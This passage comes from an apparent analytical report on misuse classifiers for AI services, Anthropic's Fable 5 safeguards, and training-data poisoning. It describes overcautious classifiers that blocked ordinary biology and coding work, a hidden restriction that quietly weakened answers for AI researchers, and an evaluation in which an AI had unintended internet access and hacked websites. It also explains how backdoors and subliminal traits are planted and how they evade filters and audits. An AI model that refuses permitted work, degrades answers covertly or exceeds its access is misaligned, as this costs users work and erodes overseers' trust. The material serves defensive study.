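| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, while successful appeals rose nearly 25-fold. Successful appeals may have risen faster because Anthropic made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously or banned accounts for different reasons. Some of the bans fall outside this report's definition of misuse, because the total includes people who broke the rules on where Anthropic offers its services.

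The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that Anthropic bans, and calculating it requires the number of innocent accounts, which these figures don't include. The share of all bans that were wrong is also unknown, because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal and the people who appealed were not a random sample. Someone wrongly banned has more reason to appeal than a fraudster does, which would make 10.6% too high as an estimate for all bans. But many innocent users may have moved to a competitor instead of appealing, so the 42,000 overturned bans probably leave out some mistakes.

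If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and Anthropic overturned no correct bans, then 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the total, were wrong. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million were wrong. For a service with 100 million innocent accounts, the same published figures would therefore give a false-positive rate of either 0.04% or 1.2%, a 29-fold difference. Reviewers can also decide appeals wrongly, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

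Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day, which 23 reviewers could handle at five minutes each. Checking every ban before it took effect would have required more than 650 reviewers. Appeals let a provider focus its staff on disputed decisions, but they can't uncover missed misuse, because users who weren't banned have nothing to appeal.

### How far AI reviewers can replace people

Language models already do much of the reading. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic Answers an Extinction Warning By Checking 481 Million Transcripts*, reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found no evidence of coordination between AI agents. People would have needed 40 million hours to read the transcripts at five minutes each.

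Suppose the example service had an AI reviewer that cost ten cents an alarm. Reviewing all 500,000 daily alarms would cost $50,000, about a seventeenth of the human wages. For 100 people to handle the rest, the AI would have to clear about 98% of the false alarms while clearing few of the 900 real cases. This is hard, because one classifier has already mistaken these benign exchanges for misuse.

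The screener and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company or were trained on similar data. Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of benign exchanges. It would confirm 5,000 of the screener's 500,000 false alarms if the two models' errors were independent, but at least 250,000 if it shared half of the screener's errors. The provider might then mistake this agreement for evidence of guilt.

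Blind spots that an AI reviewer shares with the screener are harder to notice. A reviewer that reads only flagged exchanges can't find anything the screener missed, so the provider might have it check the unflagged ones too. Suppose the screener caught 900 of 1,000 misuse cases. A reviewer with 90% recall and independent errors would find 90 of the 100 missed cases. If the reviewer also couldn't detect 80 of them, it would find only about 18 of the other 20. The provider would then believe that the screener had caught 900 of 918 cases, or 98%, when its real recall was 90%.

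The size of this problem depends on which two systems are paired. Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made different mistakes despite similar overall scores, and Anthropic's probe and separate classifier each caught attacks that the other missed. A provider can measure how much two systems' mistakes overlap by running both on the same known cases. It can also use a reviewer from another model family or give the reviewer more information, such as the account's history. A reviewer, whether human or AI, can't recover facts missing from the screener's text if that text is all it has.

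Automated monitoring can also miss problems that nobody set it up to detect. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a critical commentary, cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

Human reviewers are less consistent than a model, but a reviewer's misunderstanding affects only the cases they read, while a model can repeat the same misunderstanding across the whole service. This is why the Trust & Safety Professional Association warns of "systemic risk" when companies automate enforcement.

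A provider can use people to check the AI reviewer instead of reading every alarm, but the sample has to be large. If the AI clears 490,000 of the day's alarms and staff read 1,000 of them without finding a mistake, up to 0.3% of the cleared alarms, or 1,470, could still be real misuse. That is more than the 900 cases the screener caught, so the check would be useless. To show that the AI had cleared fewer than 90 real cases, staff would have to read about 16,300 cleared alarms without finding any misuse. This would take about 170 shifts, compared with 5,200 a day for reading every alarm, and the provider would have to repeat it whenever the model or the attackers' methods changed.

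## Where to set the threshold, and who pays for false alarms

People can't review every alarm, so a provider has to let its classifiers block many exchanges automatically, knowing that most of the users affected will be innocent. Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how likely the exchange is to be misuse, how much harm a mistaken block would do, and how much a correct one would prevent.

### The break-even probability

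Suppose an exchange has a probability $p$ of being misuse. If the provider blocks it and it is benign, the false alarm costs $c$, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)c$. If the provider lets it through and it is misuse, the result is a loss $L$ that a correct alarm would have prevented, so the expected cost of letting it through is $pL$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$pL>(1-p)c\quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

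Suppose a false alarm costs an innocent user a dollar in lost time, and a correct alarm stops a fraud that would have cost its victim 200 dollars. Blocking a flagged exchange is then worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is correct exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. Only 0.18% of the example service's alarms are correct, so blocking every flagged exchange would cost innocent users 500,000 dollars a day and save victims 180,000.

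Now suppose the misuse is work on a biological weapon, and each exchange raises the chance of a ten-billion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000. $L$ is a million dollars, and the break-even probability is about one in a million, so the provider should block an exchange even if it is 99.999% likely to be innocent. Among 100,000 such exchanges, one would be misuse. Blocking them all would cost innocent users about 100,000 dollars and prevent an expected loss of a million.

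The rule applies to each exchange separately, and exchanges just above the threshold are less likely to be misuse than the average flagged exchange. If scores are normally distributed, an exchange at the example classifier's threshold has about a one in 10,000 chance of being misuse. The provider should move the threshold to the score where flagging an exchange just breaks even. The table shows the resulting threshold for three sizes of harm, assuming each false alarm costs a dollar.

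| Loss a correct alarm prevents | Break-even probability | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.5% | 0.0017% | 66% | 17,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 90% | 500,000 | 0.18% |
| $1 million | 0.0001% | 1.1% | 99% | 11 million | 0.009% |

In the fraud case, raising the threshold turns a net loss of $320,000 a day into a net gain of about $116,000, even though the classifier misses more fraud. In the weapons case, lowering the threshold adds about 10.6 million false alarms a day but catches 89 more cases, worth $89 million.

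The weapons case assumes that one exchange in a million is work on a biological weapon, which is surely far too high. If the true figure were one in a billion, the best false-positive rate would be about 0.007%, which is lower than the example classifier's present rate. A terrible harm therefore doesn't justify a low threshold by itself, because the best threshold also depends on how common the misuse is. For biological weapons, nobody knows well how common the misuse is or how much harm each exchange does. If each exchange raised the chance of disaster by one in 10 million instead of one in 10,000, $L$ would be 1,000 dollars instead of a million.

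The cost of a false alarm also depends on how the provider responds. Wrongly banning a business's account might cost 500 dollars. If $L$ is 10,000 dollars, the provider should be about 5% sure before it bans an account but only 0.01% sure before it blocks an exchange. It therefore makes sense to use a separate threshold for each action.

### How fallback lowers the cost

A provider can reduce $c$ by having a weaker model answer the flagged request instead of refusing it. If a refusal costs an innocent user a dollar and a fallback costs ten cents, the break-even probability falls about tenfold, provided $L$ is much larger than either. The provider can therefore justify flagging requests that are about a tenth as likely to be misuse. Users may get more false alarms, though each one does less damage.

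*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the model-testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of the questions. The combined score was 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

But fallback lowers $L$ too, because the weaker model may still help an attacker. A correct alarm then prevents only the extra harm the stronger model would have enabled. In dual-use work, a fallback model good enough to satisfy a biologist may also help someone make a weapon.

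A fallback still inconveniences the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the earlier request may then set off the classifier again. Developers who connect their own software to the model get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic also charges users for some blocked requests, even when the block comes before any answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this in biology, distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing one) and the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says these categories had its lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, but innocent users whose requests are blocked by mistake are still charged.

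### Harm the attacker could have done anyway

$L$ counts only harm that the attacker couldn't have done by other means. If an attack that would do damage $D$ succeeds with probability $q_1$ with the model's help and $q_0$ without it, then

$$L=(q_1-q_0)D$$

If a search engine or another model would have helped the user just as much, $q_1$ equals $q_0$, and blocking the request prevents no harm, however dangerous it sounds.

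Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses this reasoning in one of its examples, Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbroken model that found it then would have given attackers a large advantage. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This means $L$ can shrink when a competitor releases an equally capable model, and the provider should then block less. But if every provider uses this argument, each could point to the others and conclude that its own blocks achieve nothing, even if they could prevent the harm by all blocking it.

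In cybersecurity, a false alarm can leave people exposed to attack. If a classifier stops a programmer from finding a flaw in their own software, an intruder may find it later. Suppose stopping a defender does as much harm as helping an attacker. The break-even probability is then 50%, so the provider should block a request only if misuse is more likely than not. Anthropic tries to separate tasks on this basis. It aims to let Fable 5 find flaws that many other models could find, since security specialists have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But it blocks the model from writing code that exploits those flaws.

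### The launch of Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The classifiers sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of probably benign requests as a safety margin, which makes sense under the break-even rule if $L$ is very large. In cybersecurity, the margin included a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as those to scan publicly accessible systems. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything. If a fallback costs ten cents and misuse costs a million dollars, blocking a whole subject is justified once more than one exchange in 10 million on that subject is misuse. Anthropic gave the possibility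 of catastrophe as its reason but gave no figures for either cost.

The margin also guards against attackers who can make a request look more innocent than it is. Suppose an attacker in the normal-score model can lower a request's score by one standard deviation. The example classifier's recall would drop from 90% to 61%. To restore it, the provider would have to lower the threshold by the same amount, which would raise the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1.1%. Innocent users would then get 22 times as many false alarms, whether or not any attacker actually disguised requests this way.

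### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

The 5% figure is a session fallback rate, not a false-positive rate. It includes both correct blocks and mistakes, among them the many false positives Anthropic expected from blocking almost all biology questions. It counts a session once, whether the classifier fired on one exchange or 20.

Longer sessions have more chances to set off the classifier. If every exchange has the same independent chance $f$ of a flag, the share of sessions with at least one flag among $n$ exchanges is

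$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of sessions are flagged and flags occur independently, about 0.26% of exchanges are flagged when each session has 20 exchanges, but only 0.05% when each has 100. Flags probably cluster in sessions about the same subject, however. The share of sessions flagged can also rise without any change in the classifier if people start giving the model longer tasks.

### Who got the blocks

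An average of 5% could mean everybody loses one session in 20, or that a few people lose nearly all of theirs. Suppose biologists and security workers account for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers fire in 90% of those but in only 2% of everyone else's. The average is then 4.6%, which fits Anthropic's figure, but 58% of the interrupted sessions belong to the specialists, who can hardly use the model for their work.

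Independent tests of Fable 5 in June suggest that the burden was this uneven. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports much higher rates on some other tests.

| Measurement | Share blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, reported by Anthropic | Under 5% |
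| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index tasks | About 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The last three rows show how much the rate depends on the subject, but they come from sets of difficult problems, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users had a request blocked. Overall scores can also hide these differences between subjects. Counting blocked questions as failures lowered Fable 5's score by 38 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 0.2 points on the broader Vals Index.

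Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, ran into the safeguards on launch day. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted to rewrite it in the programming language Rust. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how he prepared a detailed plan with testing instructions, and Fable 5 immediately rejected it on safety grounds and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Earlier Claude models had already helped him convert several other programs. He was asking for programming help, but his request described software for biologists, which may have been enough to trigger the rejection.

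Other blocks had even less to do with danger. Silicon Canals reports that when journalists from The Verge and Business Insider tried the model, the model passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division, said the classifier fired at the start of new coding sessions, including some where the only input was "Hello". According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers also check files, stored memories and search results that the model reads. That may explain the blocks at the start of sessions, since a disease researcher's files could set off the classifiers before the researcher has asked anything.

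People who build AI models had a different complaint. At launch, Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced language models, and did not tell users. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered, but its answers were deliberately made less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On the example service, that would be 300,000 exchanges a day, nearly all from people in one line of work.

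Anthropic ended the secrecy within days. According to its explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But each false alarm does more harm when the safeguard is hidden, because the user may trust a weakened answer or spend hours looking for their own mistake. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought the company should drop the restriction altogether.

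The break-even rule treats $c$ as one number, which hides these differences. Someone who asks one question about mitochondria gets one slightly worse answer, while a virologist may lose the use of the model and may stop trying after enough blocks. Specialists get more false alarms and often lose more from each one. Patients who might benefit from a virologist's work also lose something, even though they never see a block.

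The provider also sets the threshold, but false alarms mostly hurt innocent users and missed misuse mostly hurts the public. The provider loses some business when wrongly flagged users leave. A provider that considered only its own finances could block too much if it feared a scandal more than losing users to a competitor, or too little if it feared losing users more.

### The suspension and the new classifier

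On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

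Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass had therefore given an attacker almost nothing, by the definition of $L$ above. Anthropic considered it a minor jailbreak that reached only borderline behaviour and routine defensive work.

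The company still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure measures recall for a single technique, so it doesn't indicate how much other misuse the classifier would catch. The classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are far more common than cyberattacks.

If the new classifier only blocked help that other models would have given, the burden on users probably outweighed the benefit. But Anthropic may also have considered that a similar technique might later unlock something more dangerous, and that no customer could use the model while the suspension lasted. Extra false alarms for programmers were a small problem compared with the suspension. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

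### Narrower classifiers from August to November

Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier first. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The staff then generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier.

Anthropic's update, announced on 7 August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. But Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

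In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Anthropic later described the same improvement more narrowly, limiting the 85% figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither version gives a false-positive rate. An 85% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%, which would be very different for the people affected. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figures for before and after the change.

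Cybersecurity blocks fell next, and Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than under the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that allowed the model to look for software flaws. Exchanges that had been correctly blocked under the old policy were now allowed, which required no improvement in the classifier's ability to recognise misuse.

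Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these two categories made up nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity to produce the 55% overall drop.

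Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, and cuts of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology blocks. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and sometimes counted different things. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, the earlier margin was partly due to poor classifiers, and with better ones, many of the people it blocked could have had their answers at no extra risk.

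In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked security testing that imitates an attack and most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs professionals in those fields to apply for verified access to Mythos.

Some users also suspected hidden restrictions. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that Pietro Schirano, who says he is a former Anthropic contractor, complained that Claude models sabotaged machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research while the model was in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

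Schirano's account doesn't establish that anything beyond ordinary errors was involved. But when Anthropic limits a skill in training, every user loses it, whatever their purpose, and the loss doesn't appear in any count of blocks. A provider could reduce its fallback rate this way while making the model less useful to the same people.

### Releasing early or waiting

Anthropic defends its broad safeguards mainly by arguing that narrower ones would have taken longer. In August it said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. It gives the same reason in its developer guide, which describes fallback on every biology and cybersecurity topic as a way to deliver the model's abilities sooner in all other areas.

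This is a good argument for biology questions. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, while programmers, lawyers and physicists would have had to wait. The argument is weaker for people like Patro, who wanted help with programming, one of the areas the early release was supposed to open up. It also doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide, since a provider in a hurry has less time to find out which blocks are unnecessary.

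In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

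The break-even rule gives one reason for the change. A more capable model can help an attacker do more that they couldn't do otherwise, so $L$ rises and the break-even probability falls. With the same classifier, Anthropic would have had to block even more innocent people or accept a greater risk. A wider margin helps only if the classifier scores dangerous requests higher than most others. Waiting means every customer goes without the new model for a time, whereas in June the burden fell mostly on the specialists.

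## Why auditing training data is a different problem

A company that filters training data can be far more cautious than Anthropic was with Fable 5, because no user is waiting for an answer. If the filter wrongly discards a document, the model trains on one fewer document. The company can also take its time and rerun the filter before training starts. But a document the filter misses can do more damage than a missed exchange, since it may change the model that every later user gets.

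### What a wrongly discarded document costs

Suppose a company has collected ten billion documents for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns mainly from web text. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly discard about ten million of them, but losing 0.1% of the corpus would probably make no measurable difference. At the example service, the same rate would interrupt a million innocent exchanges every day.

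When a false alarm does almost no harm, the break-even rule justifies discarding a document on very slight suspicion. Low precision also hardly matters, because the company can discard flagged documents unread. If it flags ten million, this avoids more than 800,000 hours of review at five minutes per document.

Discarding documents unread still has drawbacks. If the false alarms fall mostly on one subject, the model may end up knowing little about it. The company may also never learn that somebody tampered with its data, in which case it would have no reason to look for the documents its filter missed.

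### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a cautious filter to keep models from learning certain hazardous biology. It searched about 410 million web documents for 6,178 technical terms and flagged those that contained at least two. In tests, the filter caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 44% to 58% of its flags were correct. More than a third of the test documents were ones it was meant to catch. Such documents are rarer in ordinary web text, so a smaller share of its flags there was probably correct.

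The researchers' strictest filter discarded every document the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million. Their two-step filter worked as a cascade, with a small classifier checking the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, this filter discarded only 0.94%. The classifier had therefore classified almost nine in ten of the strict filter's discards as harmless. A live service with the strict filter's discard rate would block about one in 12 exchanges.

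Yet the strict filter lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Several milder filters led to slightly higher scores than no filter, so some of these differences may be noise. The researchers replaced the missing text by repeating a little of the remaining text. On a version of the WMDP biology questions that hid the answer options, the score fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give.

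Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,900 chip-hours. A company has to filter a corpus only once, whereas the least compute-intensive classifier in the section on machine screening would use about that much chip time on each day's traffic at the example service.

The effect was also hard to undo. People who download a model can train it further to remove its safeguards, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This resistance is especially useful for downloadable models, because their developers can't see how people use them and so can't audit that use.

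However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood a combination of further training and such information in the prompt. The experiments were also limited to models with 6.9 billion parameters and relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts.

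The keyword search missed about 2% of the relevant documents in tests, but the models still learned little about the subject, presumably because a few stray papers weren't enough to learn it from. A filter with the same recall could fail against an attacker who plants documents and needs only a few to get through.

### How few planted documents may be enough

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that companies that train on public web text are exposed to it because almost anyone can publish such text. One aim is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger.

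Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data.

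A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training text, about a 600th of the share that earlier work had assumed. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

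The planted examples only taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. In smaller experiments that taught a model to switch from English to German, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

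Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### The recall a filter would need

If 250 surviving documents are enough and a filter has recall $r$, an attacker must plant an average of

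$$n=\frac{250}{1-r}$$

The table applies this to the corpus of ten billion documents.

| Filter's recall | Documents to plant | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.0000025% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.000025% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.00025% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.0025% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 0.025% |

Raising recall from 90% to 99% would catch only a tenth more misuse at the example service, but in training data it forces the attacker to plant ten times as many documents. The company can also accept far more false alarms to achieve this improvement. But even a filter that missed one planted document in 10,000 could fail against an attacker able to plant 2.5 million.

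The formula gives every planted document the same chance of getting through. Documents written for one purpose probably resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter with an average recall of 90% could therefore miss some attacks completely. The resemblance can also help the company, because staff who find one planted document can search for similar ones.

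Timing also favours the company. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the company inspects its data and the trained model. This advantage is smaller if the company finds the problem only after training, because it may then have to retrain the model.

Ordinary data cleaning also removes many planted documents, even though companies designed it to discard poor-quality text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that only about 0.13% of attempts to add text to other people's web pages would get that text into a training set. Most pages don't accept text from visitors, and cleaning removes most of the pages that do. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set, which the researchers still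 consider feasible.

### What later experiments found

The figure of 250 may apply only to simple behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands on a computer. The models learned from the planted documents to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training and was stronger in larger models.

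When about 500,000 planted documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts with one kind of trigger. With another kind, it did so on 10.5%. When the researchers reduced the number of planted documents for the weaker trigger to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That last result comes from a single training run. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the text mattered more.

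If 500,000 planted documents do have to get past a filter to produce a harmful behaviour, an attacker facing a filter with 90% recall would have to plant five million. Hu and colleagues still argue that filters need "near-perfect recall", partly because larger models were more vulnerable and planted documents can read like ordinary prose.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size when they planted a preference for one company over a rival. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A preference may fade more easily than a fixed command, but the two groups also used different later training, so the results are hard to compare.

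Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a model's performance on clean text grows with the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who wanted to reduce a model's general quality would therefore have to plant more poisoned data as the corpus grew.

### When every example is harmless on its own

A filter that checks documents one at a time can work only if the harmful ones contain something it can recognise. They may not when one model writes the training data for another, which is a common way to pass on skills. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on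 those numbers, and it sometimes starts to express a love of cats, although the numbers contain no reference to cats.

The effect usually requires both models to start from the same base model. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, a small enough training step on any output from the first model moves the second model's parameters towards the first's. An inspector could judge every list correctly and still find nothing wrong. Reading the lists together wouldn't help either, whereas a monitor that combines a user's requests may detect harm divided among them.

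The data can be text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model's preference can pass to a model trained on its faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The trained model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites follow-up studies that found it brittle, and Egan and colleagues mention cases where it disappeared when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

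*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that also works between unrelated models. The attack uses answers to everyday questions to pass on favourable views of subjects such as the United Kingdom. Even filters that used knowledge of how the poisoning worked flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. No threshold can make a filter like this useful, however little harm its false alarms do.

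Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this attack depended on the share of the fine-tuning data that was poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about as much effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. So an attacker would need to control a large part of a dataset. A data supplier might be able to do that, but a stranger posting on the web probably couldn't.

### Recording where data came from

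A company that records the source of every document can judge suppliers as well as text. Suppose one supplier provided all 2,500 planted documents, and the filter caught 2,250. If staff examined some of those and traced them to the supplier, the company could remove everything from that supplier, including the 250 documents the filter missed. It would also lose some good documents, but it can usually do without them.

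Records can also show which model wrote a dataset. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking sources and testing the model that generated the data may still work when inspecting the text doesn't. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text.

A record of where training data came from may name a website without showing who wrote each part of it. If an attacker adds text to a reputable site, the text may look as trustworthy as the rest of the page. Relying only on vetted sources would reduce this risk but exclude much of the web.

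Another approach is to start from a trait in the trained model and trace it back to the examples responsible. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three small models. In one model, the best method worked well for a preference for dogs but less well for a preference for elephants. Removing whole examples was less effective than ignoring individual tokens. These methods require the company to know which trait it is looking for, and it often won't.

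### Testing the trained model

Egan and colleagues found a way to look for an unknown trait in the trained model itself. They fine-tune copies of the same base model on several datasets written by the same first model, then compare how the copies' parameters change. Each copy learns different skills from its dataset, but a hidden trait should change the parameters of every copy in nearly the same way. Exaggerating that shared change can reveal the trait, and removing the change can suppress it.

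The method worked for animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it always finds some shared change, so a person still has to judge whether that change represents a trait. It also needs several datasets from the same source, and a company can identify those only if it has kept good records.

A simpler test is to question the model directly. When Draganov and colleagues did this, a language model acting as judge flagged every test of the openly biased models, but also 30% of tests of the clean one. Direct questioning worked much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. The researchers recommend combining records of the data's sources, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

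In any such audit, a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour it sets off. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general tests and a clean model scored 58.3%, so the scores didn't reveal the poisoning. More tests of the same kind would help only if one happened to include the trigger.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do, for example by restricting its access or asking a person to approve risky commands. Such a check can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows what triggered it. But users have to wait whenever the check stops a harmless command, a delay that filtering training data avoids.

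## How repeated attempts and weak penalties help an attacker

Someone who plants training documents may wait months to learn whether they had any effect, but a person misusing a live service knows within seconds whether a request got through and can try again if it didn't. Such retries are the reason for the old saying in computer security that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. How true this is depends mostly on how many steps the attack takes and what the attacker loses when the provider notices.

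### When one success is enough

Let $m$ be the probability that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. If attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-m)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

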